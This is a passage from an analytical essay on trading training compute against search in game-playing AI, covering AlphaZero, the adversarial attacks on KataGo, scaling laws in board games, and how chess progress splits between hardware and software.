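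AlphaZero could use a large neural network to evaluate positions because its TPUs perform the necessary arithmetic far more efficiently than a general-purpose processor. The size of its advantage or disadvantage therefore depends on whether the comparison is in nodes, operations, electricity or money. A forecaster can use any of these measures, but has to use the same one for both systems.

The 2020 tournament gives a second example. Copeland estimated that Stockfish with its neural network searched 500 times as fast as Leela, and the two scored almost the same. Leela's large network and the search built around it therefore made up for a roughly 500-fold disadvantage in nodes against Stockfish's small network and alpha-beta search.

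### Errors that more search does not remove

An exchange rate describes average results against ordinary opponents, but a program with an excellent average can still contain an error that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo works much like AlphaZero, and its search is limited by the number of visits, or simulations, per move.

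The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the replies, but could not see the network's weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game early. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, a second training run found a better attack, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

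The adversary's success fell as KataGo searched more, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could be from about 60% to 85%. Even so, searching more than 2,000 times as much did not bring KataGo level with an opponent that loses to human amateurs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that KataGo still missed the correct move in some positions from these games with a billion visits.

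A likely reason is that the same network evaluates every position the search reaches. Averaging many evaluations helps when their errors differ, but here the network makes the same error about the ring throughout the tree. It also directs the search towards moves it rates highly, so a capture it rates poorly gets few visits. More search helps only once the tree reaches positions where the danger is obvious.

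The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. More visits did not help, which suggests that it was not winning by looking further ahead. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

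KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, yet the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. A forecast of KataGo's rating could therefore be accurate and still not predict its results against the adversary.

Changing the evaluator helped far more than searching longer, at least at first. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, a retrained network with only 32 visits per move lost none of 50 games to the original adversary. The older network had lost most of its games even with 10 million visits. Against this one opponent, switching to the new network helped more than multiplying the old one's visits by 300,000. Part of the gain may have come from other changes to the network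 over those months.

The improvement did not hold against an adversary that adapted. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half of its original training compute, and it won 47% of 400 games against the retrained network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 17.5% of 40 games. A later KataGo network, from December 2023, was vulnerable to a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. According to *Positional adversarial training*, that attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

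Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and replacing the network with a different architecture. Some stopped the attacks that were already known, but none withstood adversaries trained against them. The 2024 version of the paper reports one successful attack that needed only 8% of the compute spent on the defence. Even so, finding new attacks against the defended systems took more training compute than against an undefended KataGo, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work.

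Search was much more effective against one of these later attacks. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a new adversary, playing a KataGo that had been through the repeated rounds of training, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Eight times the search almost eliminated this weakness, whereas the original ring attack still won most of its games after a 2,000-fold increase.

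## Where the compute goes when the evaluator is learned

The exchange rates so far leave out the cost of making the evaluator. In AlphaZero's case, most of that cost was itself search.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Training starts from random parameters, so AlphaZero's first move probabilities and predicted results are meaningless. The program plays a game against itself and runs a tree search before every move. The search assigns each move a new probability in proportion to how often it visited that move. These probabilities are usually better than the network's because the search also evaluates the positions that follow. When the game ends, the program records the result.

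The training process then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce its errors. Silver and colleagues measure the error on each position as

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's prediction of it, both between −1 and +1. The probabilities that the search and the network give to move a are π(a) and p(a) respectively. The first term grows as the predicted result gets further from the actual one. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term penalises large parameter values, which helps prevent overfitting. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network, and the cycle repeats.

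Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 400 of its 800 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 50%. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts from the better estimate and can spend more of its simulations on later moves. A single network evaluation now does some of the work that previously took hundreds of simulations.

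This works only as long as search improves on the network's own choices, and search still does so by a wide margin when training ends. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero with and without search. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero reached a rating of 2470. Without search, it reached 1777 when it played the move with the highest network probability, and 1992 when it played the move leading to the position that the network valued most.

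AlphaZero's published figures give a rough estimate of how much searching it did in training. In the chess training games, 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 positions per second. That is a quarter of its match speed on four TPUs, so each training game probably ran on one TPU. At that rate, 5,000 TPUs would have evaluated about 3.2 trillion positions over nine hours. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero evaluated about 4.8 million positions in a one-minute move, so training took as many evaluations as choosing about 675,000 moves at match speed.

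Updating the network took far less compute. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, a later study of the same algorithm, Neumann and Gros (2022) counted about 2,000 evaluations of the network for every computation that updated its parameters, and they left the updates out of their compute totals.

### Scaling laws in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much this kind of training improves play in Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one of them connects their two sides. The rules are simple and work on a board of any size. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play, which nobody can do in chess.

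Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the training runs varied in length. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pairing. Training took about 500 hours of processing on consumer graphics cards.

For each board size, Jones plotted the highest rating that any snapshot had reached with a given amount of training compute. Each curve starts flat at the level of random play, then rises smoothly by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and levels off at perfect play. When Jones rated the snapshots only by their games against one top player, the slope was 600 Elo per tenfold increase, so the slope depends somewhat on the choice of opponents.

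Jones summarised the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. This matches a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. But Neumann and Gros point out that winning two thirds of games implies a slope of only 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. With a slope of 500, doubling compute adds 150 Elo, which gives an expected score of about 70%.

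Jones also tested whether results on small boards could predict results on larger ones. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that pattern continued, an 11 × 11 board would need about 49 times the compute of a 9 × 9 board, but MoHex could no longer serve as the perfect opponent at that size. Curves fitted only to the smaller boards predicted the curves for larger boards well, and the error fell exponentially as Jones included more board sizes. Forecasters would like to do the same for AI in general, but Hex is an unusually favourable case because the rules and training method stayed the same as the board grew.

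All of these ratings are for a search of 64 nodes per move. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the search from one node to 512 and looked for combinations of training and search that reached the same rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in inference compute, until the search was down to a single node.

Jones had expected inference to need much less compute than training, because a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. The measurements are consistent with this, since training still takes far more compute in absolute terms. The fifteenfold figure describes only how much one changes when the other does.

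### Splitting a budget between training and play

Jones's result can be turned into a rule for dividing compute. Let T be the training compute and I the inference compute per move needed to reach a certain rating. If multiplying T by 10 divides I by 15, then

I ∝ T^(−1.18),

because 10^1.18 is about 15. A program that plays N moves over its lifetime uses T + N × I in total.

Raising T by 1% adds 1% of T to the bill and saves about 1.18% of N × I. The extra training is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger. The total is therefore lowest when

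T = 1.18 × N × I,

which means that training should cost about 1.18 times as much as all the play put together, or 54% of the total. Getting the split somewhat wrong is not very expensive. With twice or half the ideal amount of training, the total rises by about 30%.

A program that will play more moves should get more training, but the increase is less than proportional. If the number of moves grows tenfold, the best training budget grows by a factor of 2.9, and the best amount of search per move shrinks by a factor of 3.5.

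For AlphaZero, training equal to 675,000 match moves would minimise total compute if the program were going to play about 570,000 moves. That is more than 12,000 games, at the roughly 46 moves per side implied by the training figures above. For a single match of 100 games, the same rule gives about a ninth of the training and 14 minutes of search per move instead of one. The match's one-minute time limit ruled out searching that long, and DeepMind was not trying to minimise the compute for one match.

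This calculation is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from a single board size in a single game. The formula also stops applying once the search is down to one node, because more training can then still make the program stronger but can't further reduce the compute it uses per move.

### How large the network should be

A developer also has to divide training compute between a larger network and more training games. Neumann and Gros studied this choice in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated every run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players.

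The formula 10^(Elo/400) converts an Elo rating into a playing strength. A player's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. On this scale, a constant Elo gain per tenfold increase in some resource becomes a power law, the form that researchers usually fit to language models.

The two games gave almost identical results. When the networks trained until they stopped improving, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88, or about 350 Elo for each tenfold increase. When compute was limited and the network was the best size for the budget, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or about 220 Elo for each tenfold increase. This is less than half of Jones's slope in Hex. A player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of only 59%, so the toy model with random numbers does not hold across games. Neumann and Gros could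 not explain the difference from Hex, but suggested that it might come from the games themselves or from Jones varying the networks' depth as well as their width.

The two exponents determine how the best network size grows with compute. (Parameters)^0.88 has to grow in proportion to (compute)^0.55, so the number of parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.63. With ten times the compute, the network should have about four times as many parameters, and the rest of the increase should go to more training. Compute-optimal training ends long before the network stops improving, because beyond that point a larger network would make better use of the same compute.

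When Neumann and Gros extended this line to DeepMind's training budgets, AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero fell well below it. If the same law applied to chess, shogi and Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of training compute. This fits the published training curves, which show both programs improving very little late in training. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

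But the claim extrapolates a long way, from small networks in small games to a different kind of network in much larger games. The slopes for Hex and Connect Four differ, so such laws don't always carry over from one game to another. A network 100 times as large would also have slowed AlphaZero's search to about a hundredth of its speed.

Neumann and Gros tested this by giving fully trained Connect Four networks the same inference compute per move, so larger networks ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. With more compute per move, the trend continued to larger sizes. The break-even rule applies here too, because larger networks take longer to evaluate each position. The best network for a given training budget can therefore be too large for a given time limit.

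### Games in which larger networks played worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found a more serious problem in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size, then fell. In Oware, networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline did not come from a limit set by perfect play.

The researchers traced the problem to which positions appear most often in training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the most common positions are openings, because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move. In checkers and Oware, captures gradually empty the board, and many different games end in the same few positions. Late positions are therefore among the most common in the training data.

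In Oware, larger networks predicted game results better from late positions but worse from early ones. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions, then got worse. This is a bad tradeoff because search can easily find the right move near the end of a game, while an opening mistake is much harder to correct.

Neumann and Gros suggest that the network's targets may explain why it forgets only the early positions. The outcome of a late position is mostly settled, so its target stays the same throughout training, whereas the value of an early position changes as the players improve. This explanation is still tentative, because removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware and the pattern in checkers is less clear. Chess and Go games usually end with more varied positions, so the explanation gives no reason to expect a decline there.

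A forecaster who measured only the smaller checkers and Oware networks would have seen a normal scaling law, and a power law can't turn downwards, however well it fits the points. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more flexible formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends, so that the curve can change slope or direction. The paper reports that this formula extrapolated better than four older ones on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. But the researcher has to estimate the position of each bend from the data, and if all the measurements come from well before a bend, they contain little information about where it will be.

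### KataGo's cheaper training

The slopes so far describe a fixed training method, and a better method can reduce the compute needed by a larger factor than most hardware upgrades provide. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo from random play on about 27 graphics processors for 19 days, or 1.4 processor-years. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 years on the same type of processor, or about 50 times as much. KataGo won all three 400-game matches against ELF, by 69 to 96 Elo. The programs had equal simulations per move in one match and equal time in the other two, so KataGo was not making up for less training by searching more during play.

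One of Wu's changes reduced the amount of search in training. Each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so learning to predict results requires many games, and short searches produce more games with the same compute. But learning good move probabilities requires long searches, because a short one rarely departs from what the network already suggests. KataGo ran a long search on a quarter of its moves, trained only on those positions, and used short searches for the other moves. It averaged 225 simulations per move at first and 400 later, compared with 800 for AlphaZero and 1,600 for ELF.

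Another change had the network predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner. If the network knows only that it lost, it gets little information about which part of the board it misjudged. Wu tested the changes by removing them one at a time in two-day training runs and estimating how much longer the program then needed to reach the same rating:

| Change removed | Increase in training needed | Specific to Go? |
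|---|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37× | No |
| Trying unlikely moves without teaching the network to prefer them | 1.25× | No |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | 1.60× | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× | No |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | 1.65× | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× | Yes |

These factors multiply to about 9.1, with the general methods contributing a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones a factor of 2.6. That leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu attributed part of it to differences in implementation and also thought the short runs understated the gains. Several of the changes had little effect early on and helped more as training continued, so how much compute they save depends on how long the run lasts.

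The saving also depends on which program KataGo is compared with. Wu estimated a factor of about 10, instead of 50, against Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years. Total training compute still grew after training became more efficient. According to Wang and colleagues, the KataGo networks available in 2022 had used more than 15,000 processor-days, about 29 times as many as the original run.

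### Chess without search

If training can replace search during play, a good enough network might need no search at all. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with transformers, the type of network used in language models. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This analysis produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

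The network scores every legal move separately, and the program plays the one with the highest score. The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish reached 2713 under the conditions that had produced the training data. So the network learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish's search had found. Going from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only about 40 Elo in the researchers' own tournament, and they suggested that closing the gap with Stockfish might take a better architecture rather than a larger network.

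Playing without search still took a lot of compute. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each symbol of its input. With 270 million parameters, 79 symbols and about 30 legal moves to evaluate, this comes to roughly 1.3 trillion operations per move played. With 400 simulations at 3 billion operations each, AlphaZero used about the same amount with a smaller network, and it rated about 170 Elo higher in the tournament. The two networks were trained differently, so search may not explain the whole difference.

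The training also relied on search, since every target came from Stockfish, but the searches used far less compute than training the network. At 3 billion instructions per second, Stockfish used about 2 × 10^18 instructions to label the data. Training the largest network took about 5 × 10^21 operations, if one training example takes three times as much compute as one evaluation. Instructions and operations are not quite equivalent, but the two totals differ by a factor of about 2,000.

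Later chess networks continued in this direction. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless transformer that learned from Stockfish, this time version 17. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks built for playing strength rather than to closely copy a search engine. In one example, a network finds the only drawing move in a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. Programs that rely on deep search often misjudge such positions, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

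Leela's BT4 network reaches grandmaster level when it plays its most probable move, which takes a single evaluation, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The paper's own test against a human was small, with BT4 winning all five games against a player rated above 2100. BT4 learned from games that Leela played against itself using tree search, so it too depends on search during training.

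The strongest programs still search when they play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Leela a rating of 3444 in April 2026, about 200 points below Stockfish. Those ratings are on a different scale from the transformer's Lichess rating, so comparing them with it does not measure what search adds.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation have proved the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. His first examples were chess and Go. Researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, so they try to improve their systems by building in human knowledge. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and cheaper computation eventually allows a more general method to overtake these systems. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale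 arbitrarily" with compute.

AlphaZero is strong evidence for this view. It used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with no human games and little knowledge beyond the rules. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the first program to show that a general method could also be strong. Earlier attempts at learning chess were much less successful. NeuroChess, a 1990s program mentioned by Silver and colleagues, learned to predict game results using 175 hand-designed features and won only 13% of its games against GNU Chess, a conventional program. Stockfish's developers, who had started with a hand-written evaluator, later came to a similar conclusion and deleted it.

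Sutton's account of Deep Blue is less convincing. He presents its 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov as a win for massive search over human knowledge of chess, but Deep Blue also had a detailed hand-written evaluator, and its designers built special hardware for chess. The victory shows that search was essential, but not that the knowledge was unnecessary.

In checkers and Oware, larger networks trained in the same way played worse, which is a problem for the idea that learning scales arbitrarily. A defender of Sutton could reply that a better general method would fix this. That may well be true, but the improvement would then depend on finding that method as well as on more compute.

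KataGo's Go-specific changes, which together cut the training needed by a factor of about 2.6, show that human knowledge was still useful after AlphaZero. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, since he accepts that such knowledge helps in the short term. If the cost of computation halves every two years, cheaper hardware makes up for a fixed factor of 2.6 in less than three years. If the factor grows with the length of training, as it did for some of Wu's general methods, that will take longer or may never happen. Wu found that predicting the score and ownership still helped at the end of the two-day runs, when KataGo was playing at about the level of human professionals. Those runs were too short to show whether the advantage would level off.

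## Separating hardware from software in past progress

Sutton's argument is largely about history, and many forecasts rest on a similar reading of it. If faster hardware produced most of the past gains, a forecaster can predict much of future progress by projecting compute, but if better software did, the forecast also depends on how quickly programmers keep finding improvements. Ratings alone can't show which contributed more, because each year's best program usually ran on good computers from that year.

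AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a jump in 2008 in the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, equal to about four years of normal progress. The association had just moved some programs to much faster computers, and the program Rybka 3 had just taken the lead. Two other rating lists also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, although they had not changed their hardware. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the other two. Both hardware and software therefore contributed, but this is clear only because the other two lists happened to keep their hardware the same.

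### Fitting a line to the record

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used the historical record itself. (Neil Thompson, of MIT, is not the Thompson who built Belle.) They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990, then fitted a straight line to each game:

Elo = a + b × log₁₀(computing power).

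The slope b is the number of Elo points associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. It was 242 in chess, based on 31 programs, and 246 in Go, based on 104. The chess figure is close to the 200 points the Deep Blue team had assumed.

The researchers also reported R², the share of the variation in ratings that the line reproduces, as 0.88 in chess and 0.49 in Go. They interpreted the chess figure to mean that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance, leaving 12% for everything else, including algorithmic improvements that don't depend on computing power. They applied the same method to weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and concluded that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in all five fields.

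R² can't divide the credit in this way when hardware and software improve together. Suppose software adds s Elo points every year and a tenfold increase in computing power adds β points to a program that stays the same. In the chess data, the logarithm of computing power rises by 0.14 a year, so a tenfold increase takes about seven years, and software improves throughout those seven years. The fitted slope is then

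b = β + s / 0.14.

A slope of 242 could mean that software adds nothing and each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points. It could equally mean that software adds 20 points a year and a tenfold increase adds only about 100. If both kinds of progress are steady, the two cases produce the same points on the chart, so neither the fitted line nor its R² can distinguish them. The second case is fairly close to an earlier estimate by Grace (2013), who found very noisy evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in both chess and Go.

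R² measures how tightly the programs cluster around the line, not how much of the trend comes from computing power. If the slopes are taken at face value, growth in computing power would account for 34 of the 38 points that chess programs gained per year, or about 90%. In Go it would account for about 71 of 84 points, or 85%, although the two Go averages cover somewhat different periods. These shares are almost the same, but R² is far lower in Go because the ratings are more scattered. That may be partly because Thompson and colleagues had to infer them from opponents' ranks and handicap stones.

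Computing power is measured in positions searched per second for chess, which also depends on the software, and in floating-point operations per second for Go. The regression therefore counts faster move generation as more computing power, and a slower but better evaluator as less.

Thompson and colleagues knew that a correlation between two rising trends is weak evidence of a cause, so they gave two reasons to think that more computing power had caused the better results. First, engineers in these fields have run experiments showing that it improves results. The US weather agency, for instance, can let a forecast that must finish in one hour run for two, to see how good it would be on a computer twice as fast. Second, owners have spent heavily on larger systems, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars, which would make little sense if the extra power did not help. The researchers noted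 a possible exception in chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell.

Both arguments support the claim that computing power makes programs stronger, and the self-play experiments since Belle leave little doubt that it does. But neither argument shows how large this effect is compared with the effect of better software. For example, a developer would pay for a faster computer if it added 100 Elo, even if new software had added 300.

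A better test, in the paper's appendix, is whether larger increases in computing power from one observation to the next go with larger increases in strength. Comparing changes in this way removes the shared trend. In Go the relationship holds, with a slope of 209 and an R² of 0.24. In chess the slope falls to 93 with a standard error of 55, so the 95% range runs from slightly below zero to about 200, and R² is only 0.03. The paper describes the relationship as statistically significant in every field, but the chess result does not reach the usual 5% level. The test is demanding, because programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware and noisy data push the slope towards zero. Even so, the chess record gives little support to a precise figure like 88%.

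A forecaster can still extend the fitted line without knowing how much hardware and software each contributed, as long as both keep improving at the same relative rates. The forecast goes wrong when one of them speeds up or slows down alone.

### Swapping engines and computers

An experiment can separate the effects of hardware and software by running old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed such a test for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. He wanted to know how much progress to expect if investment in AI software grew enormously. He divided chess progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

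His design has two matches. In the first, the old engine plays on the hardware of its own time, and the tester reduces the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the tester increases the old engine's compute until it catches up. Each match gives the ratio of compute at which the engines are equally strong, but the two ratios are measured at very different amounts of compute.

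In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The new software is then worth a factor of 100 at the old level of compute and 10,000 at the new level. The extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers. This is a scale-dependent gain, an improvement whose value in compute depends on how much compute is used. If the two matches gave the same factor, there would be no sign of adaptation.

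The match on old hardware may understate what programmers could achieve, since few still try to write the best possible engine for a 1990s computer. Christiano also asked testers to use as much memory as the old computer had, and not to compare an engine on a very expensive old machine with one on a cheap modern machine.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) took up the proposal, beginning with two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. On processors costing less than $1,000, Stockfish ran at about 10 million nodes per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, an eightfold increase. In fast games, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo.

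The share of the gap that hardware closes depends on the rating list. On a public list with many different engines, the versions are 379 points apart, so hardware closes half of the gap. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where each version plays earlier ones, they are 631 points apart, and hardware closes only 30%. Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress over those eight years and software 50–70%.

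These figures do not fit together well. A 32-fold increase is five doublings and an eightfold increase is three, so by doublings alone, hardware covered three fifths of the gap. If each doubling adds no more rating points than the one before, the first three should close at least 60% of the gap, not 30–50%. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the 189 points came from short matches between the two versions, while the size of the gap came from rating lists with different opponents and time limits.

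Hippke also tried the match in the other direction. Stockfish 13 at 375,000 nodes per move scored evenly against Stockfish 3 at 10 million, a factor of about 27. That is close to 32, which would suggest little adaptation over eight years, but the result comes from only ten games and is uncertain by at least 150 Elo either way.

### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

For a longer gap, Hippke used Rebel 6, a leading commercial engine of the mid-1990s. He preferred Fritz, but its versions from that time can't communicate with modern testing software. In his first attempt, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match gave no upper limit on the rating difference. He then rented a server and ran 1,911 games with both engines on the same modern hardware. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. From these results, he calculated a difference of 941 ± 63 Elo.

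On a Pentium 90, a home computer processor of 1994, Rebel had a rating of 2415. Hippke took 3630 as the modern rating of Stockfish 13 and subtracted 941 to get 2689 for Rebel on modern hardware. Three of the four combinations of engine and hardware therefore have a figure:

| Engine | Pentium 90 (90,000 nodes per move) | Modern computer (17.5 million nodes per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
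| Stockfish 13 | No measurement | 3630 |

The total gain from the top left to the bottom right is 1,215 Elo. Moving Rebel to the modern computer adds 274 points, and then replacing Rebel with Stockfish adds the other 941. On this path, hardware contributes 23% and software 77%, the split Hippke reported.

One can also change the software first, by running Stockfish on the Pentium, and then move it to the modern computer. The split then depends on Stockfish's rating on the Pentium, which is missing. If that rating were 2700, software would contribute only 285 points and hardware 930, almost the reverse of the published split. If it were 3356, both orders would give the same split, because hardware would add 274 points to either engine.

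Other measurements narrow the range for the missing rating. In the comments under his post, Hippke reported that Stockfish 13 with 20,000 nodes per move is about as strong as Rebel with 16 million, so it should be rated around 2690. The Pentium allows 90,000 nodes, 4.5 times as many. On the curves for Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3, that increase adds 370 to 400 points, which puts the missing rating at about 3075. Working down from 3630 with the Stockfish 8 curve gives about 3200.

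With a rating of 3075, changing the software first adds 660 points and changing the hardware second adds 555. This order raises hardware's share to 46%, twice as large as before, although the engines, the computers and the total gain are the same. Hardware adds 274 points to Rebel but about 555 to Stockfish, and the extra 281 points appear only when both hardware and software change. Whichever factor changes second gets credit for them. Splitting them equally would give hardware about a third of the total gain, but this is only a convention.

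The 281 points correspond roughly to Christiano's category of software adapted to bigger computers. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues counted the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power as part of computing power's share. By that definition, hardware's share in this example would be 46%, still well below 88%, though their data cover more than twice as many years.

The factor by which better software reduces the compute needed rises with search size even more steeply than the Elo figures suggest. When Rebel searches 16 million nodes, Stockfish 13 can match it with about 1/800 of the compute. When Rebel searches 90,000 nodes, the same two curves suggest that Stockfish could match it with 8,000 to 9,000, or about a tenth as many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the efficiency gained in language models also depends on scale.

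### How reliable is the split?

The 274-point gain from hardware is the least reliable number in the table, because it combines ratings from two lists. Rebel's 2415 comes from the Swedish list of December 1996, and Stockfish's 3630 from a modern one. Elsewhere in the post, Hippke gives Stockfish 13 a rating of 3544. With that figure, hardware would account for only 188 of 1,129 points, or 17%. An error of 100 points between the lists would hardly affect the software contribution of 941, but it would change the hardware contribution by more than a third.

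The gain also looks small for nearly 200 times the compute, at about 36 Elo per doubling. Over the same range of nodes, Stockfish 8 gains about 430 points, and Houdini 3 has already gained about 650 by four million nodes. Rebel may have scaled badly because its author tuned it for much slower computers, which would be a case of adaptation, but a mismatch between the rating lists would produce the same pattern.

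The number of nodes the engines searched is also uncertain. Hippke gives 17.5 million per move, but the time limit averaged 2.1 seconds per move and the processor ran at 1.5 million nodes per second, which gives about three million. On the Stockfish 8 curve, the difference amounts to around 50 points. He also played only fast games, although he expected the results to hold at longer time limits.

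Hippke warned against quoting a fixed percentage. By his estimates, hardware explains about half of the progress over ten years but only about 22% over 25 years, because each doubling adds less to an old engine. These estimates assume that hardware changes before software; if the order is reversed, the newer engine gains more from the same hardware.

Software's estimated share also depends on which engines are compared. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) reports a comparison by Robert Hyatt using his own program, Crafty. Fifteen years of changes to Crafty added 360 Elo on the same hardware, while a thousandfold increase in speed would be expected to add about 800. On these figures, software accounts for less than a third of the combined gain, compared with 77% for Rebel and Stockfish. The 800-point figure is based on 80 Elo per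 doubling of speed, which is too high if returns diminish. The comparison also counts only one team's improvements, while Stockfish's lead over Rebel includes ideas from the whole field.

Comparing old software on new hardware with new software on old hardware avoids the problem of order. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* with solvers, programs that look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer, with 15 minutes for each problem. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the two groups solved similar numbers of problems, so two decades of software progress contributed about as much as two decades of hardware progress.

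Comparing new software alone with new hardware alone leaves out the gain from combining them. In the chess table, Stockfish has an estimated rating of 3075 on the Pentium and Rebel has 2689 on the modern computer, so the new engine on the old computer would lead by nearly 400 points.

### Hardware overhang

The missing cell matters in practice because, if new software performs well on old hardware, better methods could have produced the same capability years earlier. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which enough compute is available but algorithms don't use it well. When someone finds a better algorithm, existing computers can suddenly do much more.

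Hippke estimated the overhang in chess by limiting how many nodes Stockfish 8 could search and having it play about 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older engines. He then used old benchmarks to work out which computer could have searched that many nodes. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850 Elo, at the speed of a 486 processor sold in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Hippke put the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gap narrowed on even slower computers, because no algorithm can do much with so few nodes.

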